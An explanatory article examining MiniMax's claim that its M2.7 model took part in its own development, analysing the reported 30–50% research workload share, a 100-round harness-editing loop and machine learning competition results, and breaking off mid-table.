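# What MiniMax M2.7's self-evolution claim means for the automation of AI research

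## What is MiniMax M2.7, and what did its maker claim?

MiniMax M2.7 is a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code, from the Chinese company MiniMax. The company announced it on 18 March 2026 in *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, calling it MiniMax's "first model deeply participating in its own evolution" (MiniMax, 2026). MiniMax wrote that versions of the model had helped run training experiments and had rewritten some of the software around it during development, a process the company calls self-evolution.

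The claim bears on the long-standing question of whether a capable enough AI model could do the research needed to build a better one. If each new model were also better at that research than the one before, each improvement could help produce the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). M2.7 might be a step into that loop, or its engineers might just have been using a good tool. The answer depends on what the model did, and MiniMax's own description can be read in several ways.

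### The company and the M2 series

MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2022. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, about ten weeks before the M2.7 announcement. The offering raised HK$4.8 billion and the share price doubled on the first day, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026). By June the company was preparing a second listing, in mainland China, and China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) put its market value at about $33.6 billion.

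Besides language models, MiniMax makes video, speech and music generators and runs the chat apps Talkie and Xingye. Its staff is small, with 568 full-time employees at the end of June 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Research is its largest running cost. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives research and development spending of $252.8 million for 2025, against revenue of $79.0 million. With a small staff and research spending this high, MiniMax has an obvious reason to want its models to do some of the research.

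The M2 series is MiniMax's line of models for agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results as it goes. The company's release list, *Models*, dates M2 to 27 October 2025, M2.1 to 22 December and M2.5 to February 2026, with M2.7 following about five weeks later.

At first, customers could use M2.7 only through MiniMax's own services and resellers. VentureBeat reported on launch day that the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, remained closed. MiniMax published them in April, on the 11th according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) and on the 12th according to Dataconomy. Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run the model, though the licence forbids commercial use without MiniMax's written permission. A technical report on the whole series, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), followed in May.

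That report gives the size of the series' flagship design as 229.9 billion weights (also called parameters), of which 9.8 billion, or about 4%, are active for each token. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. The design is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer of the network holds 256 blocks of weights but uses only eight of them for any one token. This reduces the computation needed to run the model.

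M2.7 has the same basic design as M2.5. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* compares the two models' configuration files and finds the same layers, attention mechanism and experts, though M2.7 can take in slightly more text. The models differ mostly in the values of their weights, which come from training. So whatever M2.7 contributed to its own development, it did not invent a new kind of network.

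### Changing the weights and changing the harness

A model by itself only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs other software to show it the files, run the commands it writes, return the results and prompt it for the next step. This software is called the harness, which MiniMax also calls a scaffold. It gives the model tools, instructions, memory and a working loop. It may also contain skills, which are stored sets of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for one kind of task. MiniMax's office product, for example, loads one skill for spreadsheets and another for slide decks.

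If the agent fixes the bug in one file but misses the same mistake in three others, its developers can deal with that in two ways.

They can add a one-line instruction to the harness to search the other files for the same pattern after every fix. The edit takes a minute and changes nothing inside the model. Anyone can read the line, and deleting it undoes the edit.

Developers can instead change the model's weights, for instance by reinforcement learning (RL). They give the model thousands of bug-fixing tasks, score each attempt by whether the repaired program passes its tests, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model then keeps the habit in any harness. This requires a training run and produces a slightly different set of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as they would an instruction.

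Either way, the developers need an evaluation set, a collection of tasks they score the system on during development to see whether the change helped.

Harness edits can change a model's performance a good deal. When MiniMax released M2.5, it tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, in two harnesses from other developers. M2.5 scored 79.7 in Droid and 76.1 in OpenCode. The weights were identical, so the 3.6-point gap reflects the harness and ordinary variation between runs.

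*The MiniMax-M2 Series* puts the distinction in mathematical form. At step *t* the agent is in a state *sₜ*, meaning everything then in front of the model: the task, the history so far, the output of its tools. The model produces an action *aₜ*, such as a command to run. Its behaviour is a policy π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*), the probability of each action given the state, and the policy depends on the weights, written θ. The tools return an observation *oₜ*, and the next state is

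*sₜ₊₁* = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ*).

The function *f* covers what happens between one output of the model and the next, and the harness is a large part of it. Reinforcement learning changes θ, while editing the harness changes *f* or the instructions in the opening state. An agent that rewrites its own harness can therefore raise its score without changing θ, and people may reasonably disagree about whether the model has improved "itself".

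### Four claims and a forecast

In February, MiniMax reported that its earlier model, M2.5, autonomously completed 30% of all tasks in the company and produced 80% of newly committed code. The M2.7 announcement went further because it described using the model to develop models. It groups four separate claims under self-evolution.

One concerns the daily work of the reinforcement learning team. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent, which then looks up earlier work, prepares the data and starts the run. While the experiment runs, the agent monitors the measurements, reads the logs, tracks down errors and submits corrected code. People make the important decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 does 30–50% of this workflow.

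MiniMax also claims that the model built the harness in which this work happens. The company asked an internal version of M2.7 to build a research harness that different project groups could use, connected to data, training environments and computing infrastructure, with memory that persists between sessions. The model also wrote dozens of skills for reinforcement learning experiments. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the harness contains no human-written code, and "humans steer while models build": researchers set the goals, guide the agent by chat and review what it produces. MiniMax adds that the harness keeps revising itself by gathering feedback, assembling evaluation sets from the company's internal tasks, and changing its own structure, skills and memory in response.

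The claim that sounds most like a machine improving itself is about a single long run. MiniMax states on its weights page that an internal version of M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds editing a programming harness without human direction, and that performance rose by 30%. According to the announcement, that gain was on internal evaluation sets. The model's changes included the instruction from the example above, to look for the same bug pattern in other files after a fix.

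The remaining claim comes from a public benchmark rather than MiniMax's own development work. The company tested M2.7 on 22 machine learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, which OpenAI published, and reported an average medal rate of 66.6%. The medal rate is the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have won a medal against the human entrants. MiniMax presented this as a preliminary test of how far a model can get alone with modest computing power.

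MiniMax ran that kind of test because it believes self-evolution "will gradually transition towards full autonomy", as it wrote in the announcement, with AI coordinating data preparation, model training, evaluation and other stages without human involvement. The company gave no date for this forecast and did not describe M2.7 as having reached that point. In its annual report about a month later, it gave shareholders a more modest outlook, saying it expected AI in coding to move from a tool to a "colleague-level partner" over the coming year.

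### Four things the phrase can mean

"Self-evolution", like "self-improvement", can suggest quite different things, and MiniMax asserts some of them much more firmly than others.

| Meaning | What changes | What MiniMax asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Helping human researchers | People finish experiments faster | Yes, as daily practice |
| Editing a harness | The software around a model; its weights stay the same | Yes, including a long run without human direction |
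| Changing a successor's weights | The next model itself | In part: the agent works on training experiments, and researchers decide where they lead |
| A loop that compounds | Each model is better than the last at making the next | Only that a cycle has begun |

The successor's weights are the hardest case to classify. A reinforcement learning experiment produces new weights, so an agent that starts one, repairs its code and adjusts its settings has some effect on the resulting model, as MiniMax claims. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* even says that M2.7 intervenes directly "in its training loop", though "its" is loose, since the versions that did the work came before the one MiniMax released. The company also writes that the gains from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7 on tests of agent work already reflect self-evolution, along with new training data and a new reinforcement learning system, but it does not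 say how much each contributed.

MiniMax describes people as still directing the research. In the announcement, the research harness drives a cycle that "produces the next generation of models under the guidance set by researchers". In the technical report, people plan the experiments and conduct a review before any major decision. MiniMax does not say that M2.7 chose how to train its successor, or that it carried out such a training run from start to finish with nobody in charge. The agent did train models unaided in the competitions, but those were for the contest tasks, and none was a candidate to replace M2.7.

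MiniMax's language about a compounding loop varies from source to source. The announcement uses the phrases "early echoes" and "initiates a cycle", and the technical report calls the work an early operational form of self-evolution. The product page has the plain heading "Model Self-Improvement", and the entry for M2.7 in the release list reads "Beginning the journey of recursive self-improvement". All of these describe M2.7 as a beginning, but MiniMax doesn't claim in any of them that M2.7 is better than M2.5 was at producing the next model, which compounding would require.

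## How much of the reinforcement learning team's work did M2.7 do?

MiniMax's reinforcement learning team runs training that changes a model's weights, so an agent working there can directly affect the next model. MiniMax says M2.7 does 30–50% of the team's work but hasn't explained what the percentage measures. Its announcement and technical report do describe how researchers and the agent divide the work of an experiment, which narrows down what the figure could mean.

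### The Model Iteration System

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls the whole arrangement the Model Iteration System. Researchers chat with the agent, which uses the research harness that an internal version of M2.7 built. MiniMax wanted a single harness for many project groups because its agents faced "very complex and disparate working environments" in different departments.

The harness is useful to the reinforcement learning team mainly because it connects an agent to the team's data pipelines, training environments and infrastructure. The data pipelines are programs that collect and prepare training tasks. The training environments are where a model attempts those tasks, such as a copy of a software project with its tests. The infrastructure includes the clusters of chips that do the computing. These connections let the agent start a training run or change one already under way, where otherwise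 it could only give advice.

According to the technical report, the harness's skills form a hierarchy, so one skill can call others in sequence. For example, a skill for diagnosing a failed run might call one that fetches the log, then one that compares the settings with those of the last successful run. The harness also has evaluation tools, which the agent uses to score results, and safety guardrails, though MiniMax doesn't specify what the guardrails prevent. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a company diagram in which the agent also reads documentation, checks code, writes reports and updates its own memory.

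MiniMax says the harness has no human-written code, but people could still have designed it. The company says the same about the small harness it used in the machine learning competitions, yet it wrote in the announcement that "we designed and implemented" that one. Both can be true if staff worked out the design and the model wrote the code. MiniMax doesn't say how long the research harness's code is or how much correction M2.7 needed while writing it. The statement also covers only the harness. The training runs on Forge, MiniMax's reinforcement learning system for agents, which the company doesn't attribute to M2.7.

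### One experiment, from idea to review

MiniMax describes the team's routine in general terms and doesn't include a record of a real experiment. An invented example can show what the steps involve.

In training the M2 series, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax gave the model a reward at each step *t* that combined three parts:

*rₜ* = α · *rₜ*(process) + β · *rₜ*(speed) + *rₜ*(performance).

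The process part encourages good working habits, such as correctly formatted requests to tools. The speed part is larger when the model finishes sooner relative to a reference time, and the performance part depends on success at the task. The coefficients α and β set how much the process and speed parts count. Suppose a researcher thinks a larger β would teach the model to run several tools at once, but worries the model would also start to cut corners.

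The researcher discusses the idea with the agent, which helps find earlier work on the question. The experiment also needs a specification, a plan that might set the starting model, the values of β to try and the measurements to take. MiniMax calls the specification "pre-set", and the technical report describes the planning as human-led. The agent tracks the specification, puts the data and other files in place, and launches the run.

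Suppose that while the model attempts its training tasks, the agent sees the measurements swing up and down because training has become unstable. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes one possible cause. Some attempts take seconds and others take hours, so if the training program uses whichever attempts finish first, short and easy tasks fill the early batches and hard ones pile up in the later batches. MiniMax's remedy is to restrict the program to a window at the front of the queue, about 30% of the queue's length. An agent reading the logs might find that somebody had set the window too wide, and correct that one number. This would fit MiniMax's description of the agent "identifying and configuring subtle yet key changes".

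If the fault is in the code, the agent writes a fix and runs a smoke test, a short trial to check that the program starts and doesn't crash. It also opens a merge request, a proposal to add the fix to the team's shared code. MiniMax says work like this could previously have required several researchers from different teams. In the example, the researcher might have had to ask an infrastructure engineer to look at the queue, then wait for an answer.

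Researchers then review the results and decide whether to try another value of β, run a larger experiment or drop the idea. Between reviews, the agent can continue what the technical report calls "bounded analysis" without them. MiniMax calls this a "dual-loop workflow". Presumably, the agent watches, diagnoses and repairs in a fast loop, while people review the results and choose what comes next in a slower one.

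| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researcher, in discussion with the agent | Researcher |
| Literature review | Agent helps the researcher | Researcher, as part of planning |
| Experiment specification | Researchers lead; the agent tracks it afterwards | Researchers |
| Preparing data and launching the run | Agent | Researchers set the plan; MiniMax doesn't say whether a launch needs approval |
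| Monitoring, log reading, analysis of measurements | Agent | Agent, within limits |
| Debugging, code fixes, changes to settings | Agent | Agent, except for "major" or "critical" decisions |
| Smoke test and merge request | Agent | MiniMax doesn't say who approves the merge |
| Review and next experiment | Researchers, using the agent's output | Researchers |

People therefore control the beginning and end of an experiment, and the agent does most of the work in between. The diagram that The Decoder describes fits this. It marks each of five stages (planning, development, analysis, review and an iteration loop) as either run by the agent alone or needing people and AI together, so it shows no stage that people do alone.

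It is less clear how much authority the agent has in the middle. A change to the shared training code can affect every later experiment, so it matters whether a researcher reads each merge request or the agent can approve its own. MiniMax also doesn't define "major decision". In the example, correcting the queue window and changing β halfway through could each be a single edit to a settings file, but the first restores the experiment the researcher planned, while the second would alter what the training rewards. If the agent may make both kinds of change without asking, it helps determine how the next model turns out, whereas an agent limited to the first kind is closer to a technician who keeps the experiment running.

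### What the 30–50% could be counting

The 30% to 50% figure has appeared in three wordings. MiniMax wrote in the announcement that M2.7 "is capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow", referring to the reinforcement learning team's daily routine. Two months later, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* described the model as "absorbing 30% to 50% of the daily iteration workload". According to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026), a company statement on launch day put the share at about 30% to 50% of the workload "in certain research and development scenarios".

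These statements could all come from one estimate, but they don't mean quite the same thing. "Capable of handling" describes what the model can do, while "absorbing" describes what it does every day. A workflow is a series of steps, and a workload is an amount of work. The launch-day statement is the most limited because it covers only certain scenarios, and the share may be lower in the rest. Some press coverage left out that limit. The Decoder, for example, applied the figure to the "entire workflow".

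None of the wordings includes a unit. The figure appears once in the full technical report, in a sentence about debugging and settings, where MiniMax doesn't say whether it counted hours, steps or tasks. It also doesn't give the method, period or number of experiments behind the estimate.

The choice of unit could change the number a lot. In an experiment with ten steps, for example, the agent might do eight short ones that would have taken a person four hours in total, while a researcher spends six hours on the other two. The agent would then have done 80% of the steps but 40% of the work measured in hours.

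The announcement gives some indirect evidence about the unit. MiniMax describes the agent as taking part in about a dozen activities, from literature review to smoke tests, while people handle the initial idea, critical decisions and discussions. If the company had counted activities, the agent's share would be well over half. So it either measured something else, most likely researchers' time, or counted only the times the agent finished an activity successfully.

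MiniMax writes that researchers now "only interact for critical decisions and discussions". If that were true of every experiment, and M2.7 did 30–50% of the work measured by time, deciding and discussing would take up at least half of the team's working time. This is possible, since a lot of research consists of arguing about what to try. But it seems more likely that the passage describes an experiment that goes well, and that people still take over a good deal of the hands-on work in others.

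The figure also has no baseline. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the M2 models progressed from "routine debugging and reporting tasks" to the present system, so earlier models were probably already doing some of this work. If M2.5 did 25% of the work, M2.7 added between 5 and 25 percentage points. MiniMax hasn't published a comparable figure for M2.5. Its February claim that M2.5 completed 30% of tasks covered the whole company, so it can't serve as the baseline for one research team.

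Finally, an agent can add work that nobody did before, such as writing a report after every run. This raises its share of the team's total output without saving the researchers any time. A measure of time saved would exclude the extra work, whereas a measure of total output would include it.

### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose that MiniMax did mean hours. The simplest calculation treats an experiment as a fixed amount of work, done one step after another. If the experiment used to take a time *T*, and the agent does a share *p* of the work in no time at all, the remaining work takes (1 − *p*)*T*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

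speed-up = *T* / ((1 − *p*)*T*) = 1 / (1 − *p*).

A share of 30% gives a speed-up of 1.43 times, and a share of 50% gives 2 times. A ten-week project would take seven weeks at 30% and five at 50%. This calculation applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

Under this formula, the work that stays with people matters more as the automated share rises, because each further percentage point of automation adds more speed. Automating 50% of the work doubles the speed, automating 75% quadruples it, and automating 87.5% makes it eight times as fast. In MiniMax's workflow, the last work to be automated would be planning, review and major decisions, which the company still assigns to researchers.

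The real speed-up could easily be lower than the formula gives, partly because people have to check the agent's work and sometimes redo it. If checking and redoing take up a fraction *c* of the time the agent saves, the speed-up falls to 1 / (1 − *p*(1 − *c*)). For example, when *p* is 50% and *c* is 25%, the speed-up is 1.6 times instead of 2. If checking and redoing take as long as doing the work by hand, there is no gain.

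Researchers also spend part of an experiment waiting for computers. If an experiment takes four days of people's work and six days of computing, an agent that does half of the people's work instantly shortens it from ten days to eight, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. An agent that did all of the people's work instantly would still leave six days of computing, for a speed-up of 1.67 times.

| Assumptions | Speed-up at 30% | Speed-up at 50% |
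|---|---|---|
| The agent's share takes no time | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Checking uses up a quarter of the saving | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| People's work is 40% of the elapsed time; no checking | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| People's work is 40% of the elapsed time; checking uses up a quarter of the saving | 1.10 | 1.18 |

The 40% and the quarter are made up, but long waits are realistic for MiniMax. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that a single attempt at a task can last hours, and a training run needs a great many attempts. Testing the result takes computing power too. When MiniMax compared designs for the M2 network, it found that the computation needed for statistically significant results grew substantially as the tasks became more complex. MiniMax was still short of computing power in December 2026, when it introduced its later model M4. It wrote of "persistent compute constraints" and said that reinforcement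 learning and evaluation took 30–40% of its research and development computing.

The agent could also save more time than its share of the work suggests. If a run crashes at eleven at night and a researcher finds out at nine the next morning, the experiment loses ten hours, even if the repair takes ten minutes. An agent watching the run overnight could fix it before midnight, saving the researcher ten minutes of work and finishing the experiment almost ten hours earlier. It could also prevent delays from faults that once meant waiting for a colleague on another team. MiniMax claims that the workflow "accelerates problem discovery", and such savings could account for much of the benefit. However, the company gives no before-and-after times for experiments, so its account doesn't show how large the benefit is.

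A team can use the time the agent saves to run more experiments instead of finishing one sooner. If each experiment takes half as much of a researcher's time, the researcher can supervise twice as many, if there are enough chips. Output could rise further if one plan and one review cover several runs. Suppose an experiment used to take ten hours of a researcher's time and takes five with the agent, all spent on planning and review. If those five hours cover four versions of the experiment with different values of β, the researcher spends 1.25 hours on each run, an eighth of the original ten.

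Eight times as many runs per hour of a researcher's time doesn't mean eight times as much progress. The team learns less from testing four values of β than from testing four separate ideas, and the four runs need four times the computing of one. The team also has more results to check. OpenAI has reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a high in August 2026, according to the brokerage Huatai Securities in *RSI走向真实研发*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful research tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

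So a share of 30–50% could mean anything from a speed-up of about 10% to a large increase in the number of experiments. To place MiniMax in that range, we would need to know how many experiments the team ran before and after introducing the system, how long they took, and how many led to changes in a released model.

### Why outsiders cannot check the figure

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design and training of language models, notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the 30–50% figure is an internal measurement, as is the 30% gain that MiniMax reports from M2.7's long run of harness editing. He adds that the report gives too little detail for anyone else to reproduce either number, so he treats both as illustrations of how the company uses M2.7 in-house.

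MiniMax's account is specific enough to make it believable that the team uses the agent every day, and a good coding agent in early 2026 could do all the activities it lists. The percentage MiniMax reports is much weaker evidence, because it is unclear what it is a percentage of. The release of M2.7's weights doesn't help much to verify the claim, since the work depended on MiniMax's own harness, training code and computing clusters. MiniMax could test the claim better by randomly assigning similar experiments to researchers with and without the agent, then publishing the hours of work and the days to completion for each group.

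Raschka still finds the numbers noteworthy because M2.7 was working on infrastructure that later model runs use. Fixing a fault in the shared training code can benefit every later run, including those that train M2.7's successors, while reading a log for a researcher saves an hour on one experiment. A model that did 10% of the team's work, all of it lasting repairs, might therefore contribute more to the next model than one that did 50% by reading logs and writing reports.

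## What did M2.7 achieve when it ran without human direction?

MiniMax reports two tests, the long run of harness editing and the machine learning competitions, in which M2.7 worked without the planning and reviews it gets from researchers on the reinforcement learning team. The company gives more detail about these tests than about the team's 30–50% figure, and the competitions come from a public benchmark, so their results are easier to assess.

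### The 100-round loop

MiniMax describes the harness test as a cycle of six steps. Written as an algorithm, one round goes like this:

1. Read the records of failed tasks and work out what went wrong.
2. Plan a change to the harness.
3. Edit the harness code.
4. Run the evaluation set in the edited harness.
5. Compare the new score with the earlier one.
6. Keep the edit or revert it, then start the next round.

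The simplest rule for the last two steps is to keep the edited harness if it scores higher on the evaluation set than the current one, and otherwise revert the edit. MiniMax doesn't state the rule. M2.7 made the decision, so it may also have considered an edit's drawbacks or rejected a gain that looked like luck.

Suppose M2.7 finds in the records that the model under test ran the same failing command twenty times and then ran out of time. M2.7 adds code that interrupts repeated commands, and the score rises from 50% to 52%, so it keeps the edit. In the next round M2.7 shortens the instructions, and the score falls to 49%, so it restores the old text.

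No step in this cycle trains a model, and MiniMax does not report a change to any weights during the run in either of its accounts. In the technical report's notation, M2.7 could change *f* and the opening instructions, but θ stayed fixed. The model was the same in round 100 as in round 1, except that it had a longer record of what it had tried.

### What M2.7 found

Some of the gains came from sampling settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's output. For every possible next token *i*, the model produces a score *zᵢ*. The software turns the scores into probabilities using a temperature *T*:

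*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*).

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. A higher temperature makes the model less predictable because it chooses less likely tokens more often.

M2.7 also adjusted two settings that discourage repetition. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time the token appears, while a presence penalty lowers it only once. If a token with original score *z* has already appeared *n* times, its new score is *z* − *f* · *n* − *q*, where *f* is the frequency penalty and *q* the presence penalty. These penalties can stop a model from getting stuck in repetition, but a large penalty can introduce errors in code, which has to repeat variable names exactly. This makes the best combination hard to guess and worth searching for.

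The search needs little understanding, though. Five values for each of the three settings make 125 combinations, and a short script could try them all. MiniMax hasn't published the values M2.7 chose or compared its search with a script's, so it isn't clear how much the model's reading of the failures helped.

The workflow guidelines are better evidence that M2.7 diagnosed problems. One guideline is to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it. To write this guideline, M2.7 had to identify a common cause of separate failures and describe a practice that would prevent them.

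The model also added loop detection, code that identifies when an agent keeps repeating an action without making progress, so the harness can stop the agent or prompt it to try something else. Engineers who build coding agents routinely make changes like these, but MiniMax reports that M2.7 chose, wrote and tested them over more than 100 rounds without human direction.

### Which model benefited

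MiniMax wrote that M2.7 was to optimise "a model's programming performance on an internal scaffold", but didn't specify which model. It could have been M2.7, an earlier model such as M2.5, or another version under development. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* doesn't name the model either, although it classes the run as one of its "recursive scaffold upgrades" and concludes that M2.7 can improve "the infrastructure shaping its subsequent iterations".

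If the target was another model, M2.7 did the job of an engineer who tunes a product. If the target was M2.7 itself, it improved its own performance, but a better harness in round 10 would have helped it make a better edit in round 11 only if it was running inside the harness it was editing. MiniMax doesn't say whether M2.7 was set up that way.

How much the released M2.7 gained also depends on which model the harness edits were made for. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had AI models improve harnesses for one target model, then tested those harnesses with two others. On three of the four kinds of task, every harness kept only part of its gain with the new models. M2.7 would probably have gained less from edits it had made for a different model.

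### What a 30% gain could mean

MiniMax doesn't say whether its 30% improvement is relative or in percentage points. If the starting score was 40%, a 30% relative gain would raise it to 52%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would raise it to 70%.

We can't tell which is right without the starting score, which MiniMax hasn't published. The company also hasn't published the number of tasks, how much each edit contributed, or results on a held-out test, meaning tasks that M2.7 couldn't use while choosing its edits. It doesn't compare M2.7's result with what its engineers could have achieved by tuning the same harness for the same time.

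The quality of the starting harness matters a great deal. Ursekar and colleagues measured gains as a share of the possible improvement,

*g* = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score),

with scores between 0 and 1. In the 40% example, *g* is 0.2 if the 30% is relative and 0.5 if it is in percentage points. On a set of command-line tasks, Ursekar and colleagues found an average *g* of 0.132 when the models began with a simple harness that scored 24.1%, and only 0.019 when they began with OpenCode, an established coding harness that scored 38.0%. That works out at about ten points from the simple start and one point from the stronger one. A 30% gain would therefore be a fairly ordinary result if M2.7 began with a rough internal tool, and an impressive one if it began with a harness that MiniMax's engineers had already tuned for months.

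Other researchers have found large gains from harness editing that hold up on new tasks. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to improve a harness for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models developed their harnesses on 2025 problems, and the researchers then tested the harnesses on problems from other years.

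| Source of the harness | Development problems | Held-out problems | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 21.1% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| Five attempts and a majority vote | 24.4% | 24.8% | 5.00 |
| Edited by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28.9% | 23.3% | 5.74 |
| Edited by Kimi-K3 | 45.6% | 40.0% | 8.65 |
| Edited by MLExpert | 46.7% | 43.7% | 8.40 |
| Edited by GLM-5.3 | 47.8% | 48.1% | 9.39 |

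GLM-5.3's harness more than doubled GPT-4.1-nano's held-out score without changing the model's weights, so a real gain of the size MiniMax reports is quite possible. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, gained 7.8 points on the development problems and only 3.3 on the held-out ones. Its development score alone would have made the edits look more than twice as useful as they were.

The last column matters too, because an edited harness can do better just by using the target model more. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) makes this point about a set of tasks on which extra model calls raised scores on both the search tasks and the held-out ones. A held-out test can't distinguish that effect from an improvement made without extra computing. In the AIME experiment, taking a majority vote over five calls gained less than five points, so GLM-5.3's harness must have used its calls much more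 effectively. MiniMax doesn't report how much computing the target model used before and after M2.7's edits. An instruction to search other files after every fix, for instance, would make each task longer.

### How a loop can select on noise

A score on a few tasks is partly luck, so a loop that tries many edits and keeps the highest-scoring ones tends to keep edits that scored well by chance.

Suppose an evaluation set has 200 tasks and the target model has a 50% chance of solving each. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from its true value by chance, is

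√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose M2.7 makes 100 edits and none has any effect. Some of the 100 scores will be below 50% and some above it. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, which here is about 9 points. The loop would report a rise from 50% to 59%, an 18% relative improvement, with a harness no better than the first.

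This example shows a risk and doesn't estimate MiniMax's error. With 2,000 tasks, the same calculation gives an error of less than 3 points. The error shrinks if most tasks are so easy or so hard that the model gets the same result every time, and it changes if the loop runs promising edits again before keeping them. MiniMax may have done all of this. Noise as large as in the example couldn't explain a gain of 30 percentage points, but it could account for a good part of a 30% relative gain, such as from 40% to 52%.

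*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in real loops. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic and solving school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items that the loop never used. When the loop chose between versions using 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

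After the first round, most rewrites were worse than the version they would have replaced, and only 4% to 39% were better, depending on the model and the task. Loops that began with a one-sentence instruction could still achieve large real gains, mainly because the first rewrite was much better than the original.

A loop has less room to improve an instruction that is already good. Hu and Tang tested this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. When the loops used 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but on held-out items one result was 2.2 points worse than at the start and the other was unchanged. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

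Hu and Tang didn't study coding agents, so their numbers don't transfer directly to M2.7. They note that an agent's results also vary from one run to the next, which adds noise. Ursekar and colleagues did study agents, and their method shows what a controlled version of MiniMax's test could look like. They fixed the starting harness and divided the tasks into a development set, a validation set and a hidden test set. The editing model could study individual failures in the development set but saw only overall scores on the validation set. The researchers ran the hidden test after the editing model had chosen its final harness. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the best validation score the editing model saw was higher than the final harness's score on the hidden test. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell how much of this gap comes from selection and how much from differences between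 the two sets of tasks.

An edit can also produce a real improvement on the evaluation set that doesn't carry over to other tasks. If a quarter of MiniMax's internal tasks used the same software library, a guideline about that library would raise the score every time M2.7 repeated the evaluation, but it wouldn't help on tasks that don't use the library. MiniMax says its internal harness builds evaluation sets from the company's own tasks, so such gains could still be useful to MiniMax, but outsiders could learn less from them about M2.7's general ability to improve a harness.

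MiniMax could settle much of this with a small test that compares the first and last harnesses on a few hundred programming tasks M2.7 never saw during the loop. Hu and Tang found that even 64 fresh items removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### The machine learning competitions

The second test avoids some of these problems because MiniMax didn't write the tasks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning models. An agent receives a competition's description and data, writes and runs code to train a model, and submits that model's predictions. The benchmark scores the predictions against answers hidden from the agent.

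MLE Bench Lite consists of the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated low in complexity. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each in under two hours, not counting training time. The tasks include telling cats from dogs in photographs, recognising right whale calls, and predicting New York taxi fares.

To award a medal, the benchmark places the agent's score on the leaderboard from the original competition. The required rank depends on the number of teams:

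| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 200 and a gold medal a place in the top 14. Many of the human entrants competed years ago, and Chan and colleagues point out that agents can use newer techniques. A medal therefore doesn't mean an agent would beat today's experts.

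MiniMax gave M2.7 a simple harness with short-term memory, self-feedback and self-optimisation. After each round of work on a competition, the agent wrote a memory file and criticised its own result, then used the criticism for ideas to try in the next round. In the whale competition, for instance, it might have noted that its model missed faint calls and then tried filtering the sound differently. The agent had one A30, a modest data-centre chip, and 24 hours for each competition. It submitted the version that did best on its own validation data, and MiniMax repeated the whole test three times.

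Over the 24 hours, M2.7 mainly improved its competition entry, such as a whale detector or a fare predictor. In the 100-round loop, by contrast, it changed a harness that a model could reuse on other tasks. The memory files might help it make a better detector, but MiniMax doesn't report that they made M2.7 better at anything else. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* nevertheless calls this result "the most direct evidence for the self-evolution capability". It also reports that M2.7 debugged its own training scaffold and changed configuration files, but not how much those changes contributed.

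In its best run, M2.7 won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze, which is 15 medals in 22 competitions, or 68.2%. Its average over the three runs was 66.6%. MiniMax compared this with other companies' models, and the technical report says that all models shared the same harness and tools on agent benchmarks unless it notes otherwise. If each model also had three runs, the percentages correspond to whole numbers of medals in 66 attempts:

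| Model | Average medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
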